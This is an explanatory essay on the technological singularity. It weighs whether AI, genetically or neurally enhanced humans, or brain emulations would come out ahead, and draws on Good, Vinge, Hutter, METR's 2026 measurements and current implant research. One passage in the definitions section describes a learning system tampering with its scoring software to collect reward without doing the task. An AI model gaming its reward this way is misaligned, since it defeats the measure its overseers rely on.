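# After the technological singularity: whether AI or upgraded humans would prevail, and what the resulting agents would pursue

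## What is the technological singularity, and who is expected to come out of it ahead?

The technological singularity is a hypothesised period of self-accelerating technological change driven by greater-than-human intelligence. Writers disagree about when it would start, how long it would last and what would cause it, but they agree on its scale. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) describes an event or phase that would radically change human civilisation, and perhaps human nature, before the middle of this century.

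The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics, where it means a point at which some quantity, such as the density at the centre of a black hole, becomes infinite and the usual description breaks down. The mathematician John von Neumann applied it to history in a conversation that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam wrote up in 1958, though he seems to have meant ordinary technical progress speeding up. The present meaning, which focuses on superhuman minds, comes mostly from the statistician I. J. Good and from Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction novelist.

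### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Because designing machines is intellectual work, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good's best-known conclusion is that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Later writers often omit this condition. For example, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, ends his quotation of the passage just before it.

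Chalmers fills a small gap in the reasoning by explaining why a machine that designs better than people can design something better than itself. Suppose people build a machine, M1, that is better than they are at designing machines. M1 can then design a machine, M2, that is more intelligent than any that people can design. Since people designed M1, M2 must be more intelligent than M1. The same reasoning applies to M2 and to each machine after it.

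Chalmers also breaks the argument into three premises, so that a sceptic has to pick one to deny:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence, which Chalmers sets at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

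Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a decision not to go ahead, or active prevention. The argument depends most on the third. Good's reasoning gives a sequence of increasingly intelligent machines, but it doesn't establish how large each step is or how long it takes, and critics of the explosion focus on that gap.

I. J. Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but thought it somewhat more likely than not by 2100.

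### Vinge's four routes

Good wrote about machines, but Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, also considered enhancing humans. He saw four ways to reach intelligence above the human level, only one of which is an AI project in the usual sense. Researchers might build computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity. Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain directly. The first three depend on better computer hardware. Because hardware had improved steadily for decades, Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

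He called the networks and the interfaces intelligence amplification, and he thought this a much easier route than pure AI. Evolution has already solved the hardest design problems for humans, so building on a working mind ought to be simpler than working out what a mind is and then making one from scratch. He reckoned that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He suggested letting teams of people and programs enter chess tournaments to see what they could do together.

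Vinge had hoped that amplification would also be safer, since people would take part in the transition, but he ended up unsure. He reasoned that amplifying individuals creates a "rather sinister elite", and that humans have evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be gentler. He also did not expect anyone to be able to stop the transition, because each improvement brings such a large economic and military advantage that a ban would only ensure that somebody else gets there first.

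Vinge thought the prospects were bleak for people who stay as they are. He argued that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. The best outcome he could imagine was that upgraded humans become humanity's successors and treat those who decline the upgrade kindly.

### Two scenarios under one name

Vinge's list mixes two different futures, which Eden and his co-authors separate. In the first, software minds improve themselves in a runaway cycle, each generation smarter than the last and quicker to arrive, until artificial superintelligence appears. In the second, people amplify their own abilities until a posthuman race emerges that has overcome ageing, disease and death. Transhumanists, who favour using technology to overcome human limits, expect this posthuman future, but they disagree about what posthumans would be made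 of. Eden and colleagues report that some think posthumans will keep a biological core, while others expect scanned human brains to run as software.

Both scenarios are called singularities because they combine acceleration with discontinuity. Eden and colleagues find this combination in every account of the singularity: some quantity grows at an increasing rate, and the growth ends in a break with the past. The usual argument for expecting a singularity is that technological progress has long been accelerating, there is reason to think it will keep accelerating for some decades, and if it does, its achievements will be large enough to transform bodies, minds and economies. In the 1900s, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated similar curves from coal consumption and arrived at a date of about 2025. Critics reply that such curves level off. Even if they don't, they can't show whether machines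 or enhanced humans would be the most capable. Good's argument doesn't settle this either, because it requires a designer that can make a better designer, which could be a machine or an enhanced human able to devise the next enhancement.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the idea, stands between the two camps. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he dated the singularity to around 2045 and predicted that people would merge nonbiological intelligence with their own brains, and that the nonbiological part would come to do most of the thinking. It is not obvious whether the result would be an upgraded human or an AI with a human ancestor. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter took the second view in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), arguing that only the artificial part of an augmented brain could undergo an intelligence explosion and that the biological part would end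 up superfluous. According to *Thoughts on AI pause*, an essay on Magnus Vinding's website, the phrase "dominated by AI" might mean that machine-learning software holds power, that copied brains do, or that humans stay in charge but upgrade themselves so far that most of their intelligence counts as artificial.

These expectations differ partly over what to call the winner. I. J. Good expected machines to come out ahead, under human control if all went well. Kurzweil expects the winners to be people who have become mostly machine. Hutter expected a society of software minds, some perhaps copied from human brains, which unaccelerated humans could only watch passively, unable to follow what was happening.

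### Speed is not intelligence

The 'singularity' can also mean either a speed explosion, in which minds run faster and faster, or an intelligence explosion, in which they get smarter. The standard illustration of a speed explosion goes back to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Hutter and Chalmers both quote a compact version that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996.

Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of work by the people who design computers. Now let AIs that think at human speed take over the design. After two years they have doubled the speed of computers, and because they run on computers they now think twice as fast. The next two years' worth of work takes them one calendar year. The one after that takes six months, then three months, then six weeks. The total calendar time is

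2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years.

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. At t years from the start, speed is 1/(1 − t/4) times its starting value, which gives 2 after two years, 4 after three, 8 after three and a half, and no finite value at four. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense. The AIs would experience every doubling as taking two years, so they would live through an endless future while four years pass outside.

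Hutter and Chalmers both accept that physics rules out the infinite version, but a finite version still allows a huge increase. Twenty doublings make a factor of about a million, and on this schedule the twentieth is complete about two minutes before the four years are up. The schedule depends on every part of the work speeding up along with the thinking, including the building of chip factories. Yudkowsky later marked his essay obsolete.

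Hutter argues that these very fast minds need not be any smarter. If a mind and its whole environment speed up together, nothing changes for it except that the outside world seems to slow down. If the mind alone speeds up, it has more time to think about each thing it observes, so its decisions should improve, up to a point. A player who already knows the perfect strategy for noughts and crosses, for example, gains nothing from thinking a thousand times faster. Vinge similarly doubted that a dog's mind, run at enormous speed, would reach even one human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog.

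Hutter cautions that whether intelligence appears to "explode" depends on how it is measured. If a chess program's skill, I, rises steadily towards perfect play, scored as 1, its score never exceeds 1. But if someone reports 1/(1 − I) instead, the same program's score goes to infinity. Claims about an intelligence explosion therefore need a meaningful scale, and there is no agreed one for minds in general.

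The speed and intelligence explosions are logically independent, and Chalmers points out that they would work well together. If each two years of work produces a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, speed and intelligence both pass every finite level within four years.

### Some terms

What the resulting minds would want is still an open question, and three terms are useful for discussing it. An *agent* is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person or a chess program. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps to reach a final goal. For someone who buys a train ticket to visit a friend, the visit is a final goal and the ticket is an instrumental one.

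A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as high as possible. A chess player might give a win 1, a draw 1/2 and a loss 0. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds the results. A move that guarantees a draw is worth 0.5, and a gamble that wins four times in ten and otherwise loses is worth 0.4, so this player takes the draw.

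A *reward signal* is a number given to a learning system, during training or operation, as a measure of how well it is doing. For example, a chess program in training might receive +1 each time the scoring software records a win. The reward signal is easily confused with the utility function, which is about what happens on the board. Tampering with the scoring software would produce the +1 without any chess being played.

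Human minds might keep up with AI in two ways, augmentation and emulation. *Augmentation* means raising human intelligence with drugs, genetic changes, implants (such as one that improves memory) or close coupling with computers. An *emulation* is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that brain would. An emulation of a mathematician, for example, could continue a proof that the mathematician had left half-finished.

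Last, a *singleton* is a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. Examples would be a world government that no state could defy or a single AI that controlled every army. According to *Paths to singleton*, an essay on Ben Hoffman's website, an intelligence explosion might produce a singleton, which would then have both the means and the motive to stop any rival from appearing.

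### Where AI stands in late 2026

Good's loop needs machines that can do AI research. The nonprofit METR tracks progress towards this by measuring the length of the tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that this length doubled every four months in METR's original chart, an eightfold increase each year, and that an update released on 20 November 2026 found some capabilities still growing exponentially. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR the same day, adds that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

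METR's estimate of how fast task lengths are doubling is more reliable than its estimates of the lengths themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, whereas a plausible systematic error in the human timings would shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 either way. The tasks also mostly have checkable answers. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reports. Real work is also messier than a test, and Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% reliability, task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times those that OpenAI finds in its internal use.

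In an intelligence explosion, AI would shorten the time to the next improvement, whereas a constant doubling time, however short, is ordinary exponential growth. There is now some direct evidence that AI is shortening that time. METR spent three months inside the AI company Anthropic and, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), estimated that progress there is about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), with AI accounting for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. The estimate led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who wrote the update, all to forecast that AI researchers better than the best human teams will arrive during 2027. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

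Even if the estimate is right, reaching automated research sooner does not mean that an explosion will follow. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the feedback loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort yields better models. He considers the new evidence strong for the first link but much weaker for the second, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and a shortage of it could still slow the whole loop.

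Current forecasts of when AI will surpass human experts differ, largely over how much automated research would speed up further progress. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best human experts in every field by 2030, because automated research would pack so much progress into a single year. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI more competent than any human expert, and that his median date for full automation is 2040.

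Erdil is skeptical of a feedback loop that runs on software alone, in which AIs keep finding better ways to use a fixed stock of computers. In 2012, Hutter also thought an explosion with fixed computing resources implausible. Daniel Kokotajlo, who debated Erdil and was among the forecasters who revised their dates after METR's estimate, puts the chance of an explosion before 2029 above 50%.

If a singularity does come, on either man's schedule, it is an open question whether AI, enhanced or copied human minds, or neither would come out ahead, and what the agents that did would try to achieve.

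## Can enhanced biological humans keep pace with machines?

Augmentation has a head start over AI because the human mind already works. Vinge based his case for amplifying human intelligence on this, and he saw a possible precedent in the origin of life. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that biological life began as an adjunct to something more primitive, based on growing crystals. Superhuman intelligence might likewise start as an attachment to human brains. Vinge therefore wanted researchers to build composite systems in which living tissue supplies guidance and any other abilities that engineers can't yet build into hardware.

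Vinge thought that a link into the brain carrying 100 bits per second would already help stroke patients a great deal, and that because people learn so flexibly, the electrodes might not have to hit exactly the right neurons. Tapping the optic nerve might give about a million bits per second, but would require an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes. Adding a fast new channel to the ones the brain already has would be much harder. He suggested placing the electrodes while the brain was still forming in the embryo, and trying this in animals first.

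The weak point in this case is the premise that AI builders would have to work out what a mind is before they could make one. Developers train today's systems on huge amounts of data and understand only part of what goes on inside them, so they skipped the step that Vinge expected to slow AI down.

### Pearce's biointelligence explosion

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the philosopher David Pearce applies Good's feedback loop to biological humans. In his scenario, people rewrite their own genes, become more intelligent as a result, and use that intelligence to rewrite their genes again.

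How fast this loop runs depends on which cells they edit. Changes to the germline (eggs, sperm and embryos) only take effect in the next generation, and Pearce expects the gains to build up over hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. He does not count this as a singularity. Somatic editing changes cells in a living person, so one person could go through many rounds. Pearce expects "biohackers" to start with single genes later this century, then edit clusters of genes, and then hundreds at a time. They would also grow new brain tissue from stem cells, and perhaps enlarge the skull to make room for it.

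Biohackers would use AI to simulate a genetic edit, adjust it and simulate it again, so better AI would mean better edits. Most would rely on user-friendly editing software, so few would need to understand the genome in detail. Pearce expects this to lead to symbiosis between biological humans and AI, followed by a transformation of both, and thinks it premature to assume that machines will simply replace people.

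His own example shows how hard the editing would be. Mice with extra copies of the gene for a receptor called NR2B learn faster than ordinary mice, but they also seem to feel more pain. A person who copied the change might add a variant of a second gene, SCN9A, to dull the pain. That variant could have side effects too, and the number of possible interactions grows very quickly with each additional gene.

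Testing is the larger problem. Pearce accepts that proper trials of such changes in long-lived humans would take decades, and that ethics committees would probably reject most proposals. He relies instead on people who experiment on themselves, and he expects accidents. But a loop of self-improvement needs some way to tell whether the last change helped. If people wait decades to find out, the somatic route is not much faster than the germline one, and if they don't wait, some of the edits will make them worse.

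Pearce also argues that digital computers are not conscious and that consciousness does important computational work, so machines would lack something that enhanced humans have. He may be right about consciousness, but whether humans can keep pace depends on what machines can do, and the AI systems that METR tests complete their tasks whether or not they are conscious.

### The merger

The best-known supporters of augmentation want to join human brains to AI. Kurzweil told Fortune (2013) that in the 2030s devices the size of blood cells would enter the brain through the bloodstream and connect it directly to the cloud. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a start-up developing a brain-computer interface (a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both). Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that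 Kurzweil sees the smartphone as a barrier that slows access to AI, and wants to merge it with the brain.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has argued that humans should merge with AI to survive. In 2017 he wrote that a merge was "probably our best-case scenario" (quoted in Center for Genetics and Society, 2026). According to The Debrief, he reasoned that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so everyone should be on one team. The alternative he described was for humans to be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer's main software and then has nothing left to do.

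Elon Musk makes a similar case for his implant company, Neuralink. Testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026, he described Neuralink's goal as "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis", as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. Ma (2024) reports in *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a pro gamer* that the company's long-term aim is to bring about a closer symbiosis by letting people communicate at higher bandwidth.

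Some supporters think competition will bring the merger about whether or not it is wise. D. Scott Phoenix told the TED conference in 2026 that people will resist brain chips for a while, as they did smartphones, and then give in because a colleague has one. This could well be true, but it only concerns competition between humans. An implant could give a worker a decisive advantage over a colleague and still leave both far behind the AI.

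Altman's more recent *The Gentle Singularity* describes the change as gradual. It suggests that by 2035, a materials science breakthrough one year might lead to true high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces the next. Some people would then "plug in", while many others would go on living much as before.

### What implants do in 2026

Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received the first Neuralink implant in January 2024. In *The Merge*, Vance describes how a surgeon removed a disc of skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Arbaugh moves a cursor by thinking about where he wants it to go. He used to tap a screen with a stick held in his mouth, and now browses the web, plays chess and video games, and designs 3D models.

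More than 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's studies since then. In November 2026 the company announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, points out that the implant is still experimental and does not restore movement, sensation or natural speech. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists active studies on controlling robotic arms and decoding words from brain activity, and an upcoming study on vision. Decoded speech has come closest to ordinary human performance. According to Moran (2026), in *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials*, people now use such implants at home, at speeds approaching natural conversation.

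These are large gains for people who have lost the use of their hands or voice, but they bring users closer to the level of someone who can type and talk, which is where the merger would have to start. Musk has said that healthy people could have implants by 2030, as IBTimes UK reports in *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'*.

One obstacle is that electrodes cover so little of the brain. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) states that 1,000 electrodes can capture at most 0.001% of it. Aleph is developing a rival technology and has an interest in making electrodes look limited, but nobody disputes that their coverage is small. This matters because thoughts are spread across the whole brain, while moving a cursor takes signals from only a small patch of motor cortex.

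Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, launched in January 2026 with $252 million to work on this problem. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* describes its plan to read brain activity with ultrasound. Today's implants reach a few millimetres into the brain, while ultrasound can reach many centimetres and pick out details a tenth of a millimetre across. Ultrasound alone gives a weak signal of what neurons are doing, so Merge wants to add proteins to the neurons to make their activity easier to detect. The first device might sit on the membrane that surrounds the brain, and a later one might not need surgery.

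Doctors can't use most of this technology yet. The company hasn't said how it would get the proteins into the neurons. Gene therapy is the likely method, but no current gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and making enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Alex Blania, another co-founder, says the work will probably take many years. Subsense, which Kurzweil joined, is at an even earlier stage. It hopes to get magnetically controlled nanoparticles into the brain through the nose, and is still experimenting on mice.

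Sumner Norman, a scientific founder of Merge, argues that restoring abilities and adding new ones lie on a continuum, so a device that does the first will eventually do the second. This is plausible for input and output, since an implant that lets a paralysed person type might one day let anyone type faster than fingers can. But someone who types faster still has the same thoughts, and no implant in these trials has been shown to make a healthy person more intelligent.

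### Embryos, genes and the twenty-year wait

Genetic enhancement can target intelligence, and a crude version is already on sale. Nucleus Genomics, an American start-up, offers parents who use IVF a prediction of each embryo's IQ. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the company's model projects a difference of 14.3 points among ten embryos. IQ tests are scaled so that about two-thirds of people score within 15 points of the average.

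The expected gain for parents is less than 14.3 points. If that figure is the gap between the highest and lowest of the ten embryos, the highest is only about seven points above the average, which is what parents would get on average by choosing at random. This estimate assumes that the model is accurate, which is disputed. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, notes that tests can reliably detect an extra chromosome or a mutation that causes a disease by itself. Professional organisations have called the promise of smarter children premature and reckless, and scientists are divided.

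If the seven-point gain is real and every family repeats the selection equally well in every generation, raising the average by 30 points would take four or five generations, or more than a century. About one person in fifty reaches that level today. This fits Pearce's view that the germline route is slow.

Editing could in principle go further than selection, which only lets parents choose among combinations of the genes they already carry. In *Optimized Offspring*, D'Agostino (2026) argues that embryo editing tightens the feedback loop between cultural and biological evolution, though she considers its effects on the species unclear. But it is hard to know what to edit. Pearce himself noted that common single-letter differences in protein-coding genes explain only a small percentage of the variation in IQ scores.

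Even with a perfect edit, the child would have to grow up. If parents chose an embryo in December 2026, the child would be born in 2027 and turn twenty in 2047. The child would be a toddler in 2030, the year by which Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human experts, and about thirteen in 2040, Ege Erdil's median date for full automation.

Somatic editing would avoid the wait, which is why Pearce's explosion depends on it. The researcher Carl Shulman doubts that it can produce such large gains. In a comment on *We have to Upgrade*, a 2023 forum post that argues for augmentation, he observes that much of the variation in human ability arises during early brain development, through genes that are active then. An adult's brain is past that stage, so changing those genes would have little effect. His point leaves room for small gains, but those would not start an explosion.

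### Why the biological part falls behind

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to AI development, flatly say no to the question *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* They compare augmented humans to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, the year of Ford's Model T. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car may be possible in principle, they argue, but nobody could have built one before the racing car, or at around the same time, even with a twenty-year head start on the first mass-market car.

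Their case against interfaces is more specific. Screens already deliver information from the internet to the brain through the visual system, which absorbs it very well. To beat reading, an implant would have to fit new knowledge into a person's existing beliefs and skills, and scientists are far from knowing how the brain stores those. Keyboards, mice and steering wheels are also hard to beat for sending information out. Even if an interface let a person control ten computers at once by thought, an AI might control a million, ten thousand times faster.

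Hutter thinks physical and biological constraints probably rule out a singularity based on drugs or genetic engineering. He also thinks better engineering of brain-machine interfaces would not remove the limit on how much information the brain can take in and process. Superhuman software could slow down and pass people information at the fastest rate they can digest, but that rate would stay fixed while the software sped up. A brain coupled to a machine could therefore keep pace only for a while. After that, either the link stops being useful or so much of the person's thinking happens in the machine that the person has in effect become software.

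Shulman expects the available enhancements to keep humans level with advanced AI for no more than "a few weeks or months", because AI research would rapidly improve the machine half of the partnership while the human half changed little.

He gives no calculation, but steady exponential growth would make a figure like this unsurprising. Suppose AI's ability doubles every four months, roughly as fast as METR's task lengths have grown recently. If enhancement made people twice as able just as AI matched them, AI would catch up again in four months. If it made them ten times as able, AI would need log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 doublings, or about thirteen months. Task length is only a rough stand-in for ability, so these numbers are not a forecast, but they show why a one-off improvement would keep people ahead only briefly if AI's ability kept doubling.

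The same problem appears inside a single project. As an illustration, take a job that would occupy a person for 100 hours, and suppose that a share *s* of it needs a biological brain while AI does the rest *k* times faster. The total speed-up is

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. With *s* = 0.1 and *k* = 100, the person still spends 10 hours on the job, and the AI's share falls from 90 hours to 0.9. The total is 10.9 hours, so the team is about 9.2 times as fast as the person alone. The person's 10 hours remain however fast the AI becomes, so the speed-up can never exceed 10.

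| Case (invented numbers) | Hours for the job | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Brain needed for 10%, AI 100 times faster | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| Same, but AI 1,000 times faster | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| AI 100 times faster, brain doubled in speed | 5.9 | 16.9 |
| Brain needed for only 1%, AI 100 times faster | 2.0 | 50 |
| No brain needed, AI 100 times faster | 1.0 | 100 |

The second and third rows are a good argument for augmentation. Once the AI is fast, making it another ten times faster hardly helps, while doubling the human's speed nearly halves the total time. A company in this position would pay a great deal for enhanced staff, though the last row shows that it would pay even more to do without them.

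Whether AI could do without human brains depends on why they are needed. If a tenth of the job can't be done without one, AI can never finish alone, and humans are in no danger of losing the race. Hutter, Shulman, and Yudkowsky and Soares all assume that this share will shrink. Vinge's description of composite systems also suggests this, since the brain was to supply what engineers could not *yet* build. One reply to *We have to Upgrade* mentions "cyborg periods". In each field, humans are at first better than AI, then humans with AI are better than either, and finally AI does better alone. On this view, the human-machine team that the merger promises would work, but only for a time.

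### Steering instead of keeping up

Supporters of augmentation can reply that humans don't need to keep pace with machines. If people set the aims and AI does the work, people need enough understanding to choose well, and speed matters much less. *We have to Upgrade* imagines humans as something like the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, attached to a much larger artificial cortex.

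This is a better argument than the one for keeping up, because choosing a direction can take very little time or bandwidth. Picking one of two plans takes a single bit, but working out which one to pick is slow. If AI works 100 times faster than people, it could do another 100 hours' worth of work in the hour someone spends checking what it has done, so people would soon have to base their choices on summaries written by the AI itself.

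Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, builds a simple mathematical model of this limit. Kitamura assumes that for consent to be genuine, the thinking that makes a decision a person's own must happen in that person's brain. A machine can prepare the decision, but the brain has to process whatever passes between them, so the brain's capacity limits the amount of genuine consent, however powerful the machine becomes. AI's ability grows exponentially in the model, so it eventually passes this limit, and interfaces alone are no longer enough.

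Kitamura proposes adding brain organoids, living brain tissue grown from stem cells, which would raise the cap. Adding more tissue increases the risk that the user becomes a different person, so he favours combining a smaller amount with an interface. The model leaves out how anyone would build this, and its main result follows almost directly from the assumption about consent. People delegate decisions to doctors and lawyers they can't fully check and usually regard the outcome as their own choice, but this works because they have grounds to trust those professionals. The model is therefore best read as an account of steering without trust.

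Trust is also central to Shulman's objection to using interfaces for control. He argues that people shouldn't give an advanced AI read and write access to their brains if they don't trust it, and that an AI trying to help will understand them perfectly well when they speak. He thinks the bottleneck is the speed of human thought, which a wider channel doesn't increase. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) endorses high-bandwidth interfaces but adds to the worry, because it predicts that they will use AI to interpret a person's intent from limited and noisy signals. People using such an interface to control an AI would then rely partly on AI to work out what they wanted.

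Shulman sees one special use for interfaces. If they could show whether someone is telling the truth, the leaders of the United States and China might use them to check each other's sincerity about a treaty on advanced AI. That would help people steer AI development without requiring either leader to be smarter.

### Could smarter humans help before AI pulls ahead?

A more modest hope is that enhanced humans could do something useful before machines overtake them, such as working out how to make advanced AI safe. The critics accept this in principle. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity should augment people because smarter humans might find a way out of the danger, even though they could never compete with superintelligence. Shulman likewise says the value of enhancement would have to come mainly from better early decisions.

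Human enhancement may take too long to keep pace with AI. *We have to Upgrade* estimated in 2023 that upgrading humans would take about fifteen years and that people would keep control of AI for about six, and concluded that more people should work on brain-computer interfaces. Several replies called fifteen years far too optimistic. One commenter argued that even if scientists already had a method that reliably made chimpanzees much smarter, testing it and adapting it for humans would take fifteen years, and no such method existed. Another had begun a neuroscience doctorate to work on enhancement, but came to believe that substantial gains were 50 to 75 years away. This commenter left to work on AI safety, reasoning that an hour of effort does more to delay the loss of control than to speed up enhancement.

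AI might shorten the wait by doing the biological research, though it could not make children grow up faster. Altman's scenario, with a materials breakthrough one year and high-bandwidth interfaces the next, depends on something like this speedup. But an AI that could compress decades of neuroscience into a year would probably be ahead of humans already, so the enhancement would arrive too late to help with the transition.

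Research on enhancement could also speed up AI. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that if neuroscientists began to decode how the brain represents knowledge, AI researchers might use the partial results before anyone had built a working implant. This is one reason they treat augmentation as an addition to a halt in AI development, not a substitute for it. A halt of several decades would give children born through embryo selection today time to grow up and contribute. Without a halt, Shulman sees more promise in having early advanced AI develop brain emulations, which, unlike living brains, people could copy and run faster.

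## Could human minds copied into computers take the lead?

Emulation would keep the human mind but replace the biological brain that holds enhanced humans back. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) compares emulation to porting a program to a new kind of computer. Programmers can port software without understanding it, as long as they know the programming language. Likewise, engineers who knew how each small part of a brain responds to its neighbours could copy a whole mind without knowing how it thinks.

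### From a brain to a program

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which has to reproduce how a brain's components cause each other's activity, from a simulation, which only has to match the brain's outputs. A chatbot that writes like a particular person is not an emulation of that person, because nothing inside it corresponds to the person's neurons.

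To build an emulation, researchers first record living neurons, using implanted electrodes or proteins that glow when a neuron is active, to learn how the cells respond to their inputs. They then map the wiring in dead tissue by cutting the brain into very thin slices, imaging each slice with an electron microscope and using software to trace every neuron from slice to slice. Human proofreaders correct the software's errors, and the finished map is called a connectome. A newer method makes the tissue swell to about twenty times its size, so that the connections are visible under an ordinary light microscope. Finally, they write equations for each neuron, link them according to the map, and adjust them until the model's activity matches the recordings.

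The model also has to learn, and learning is harder to reproduce. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 analysis, notes that scientists know a good deal about how neurons respond over milliseconds but much less about how connections change over hours and days. Microscopes that can resolve single connections destroy the tissue, so nobody can watch the same connections change in an intact brain. Without rules for these changes, an emulation might behave plausibly for a few minutes but could not form new memories. If the rules were slightly wrong, it might resemble a person on a long course of drugs, recognisable but with a different personality and way of learning. An emulation that can't learn could hardly do research, so it could not take part in an intelligence explosion.

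### What a copied mind could do

A working emulation would avoid the main limits of biological enhancement. A child takes twenty years to grow up, but a copy of a trained adult could start work as soon as a computer was available. Every gene-editing experiment puts a person at risk, whereas an emulation could save a backup first and restore it if the change did harm. Backups would also make emulations nearly immortal, if they could afford the storage and a new computer.

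Emulated minds could also think faster than people. Hanson imagined them running about 260 times faster, in bodies 7 millimetres tall that could move quickly enough to keep up with their thoughts. This would need computers far beyond today's. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes the largest attempt so far, in which researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. Simulating five minutes of brain time took about ten hours, mainly because the chips had to wait for signals from one another. The 2026 analysis estimates that a well-designed emulation could run at up to five times human speed on current hardware.

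### How far the work has got

Nobody has yet recorded the whole brain of any organism at single-neuron resolution. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the closest attempts cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half the neurons of *C. elegans*, a worm with only about 300. Even the worm is difficult to record, because it bends and swings its head faster than tracking software can follow.

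Wiring maps are further along. Researchers have complete maps for the worm and the fruit fly, but the largest detailed maps in mice and humans cover about a cubic millimetre, which is 0.00007% of a human brain.

In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system. Google produced the map with the research institute HHMI Janelia and other partners. It contains more than 166,000 neurons, and programmers soon had it "playing" video games, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Mineault (2026) examined these demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. In most of the demonstrations whose code he could find, the fly's brain did not really turn sensations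 into movements. One programmer admitted that their demonstration had learned a single music track and made little use of what the fly "saw".

Mineault explains that a connectome gives the number of connections between neurons, but not their exact strength or delay, or the electrical properties of each cell. The wiring alone can still reveal a surprising amount. In 2024, a team gave every neuron in a model fly brain the same properties and activated the neurons that taste sugar. The model's activity matched recordings from feeding flies reasonably well. This may work less well for people, because wiring varies little between flies, while much of what the human cortex does depends on learning.

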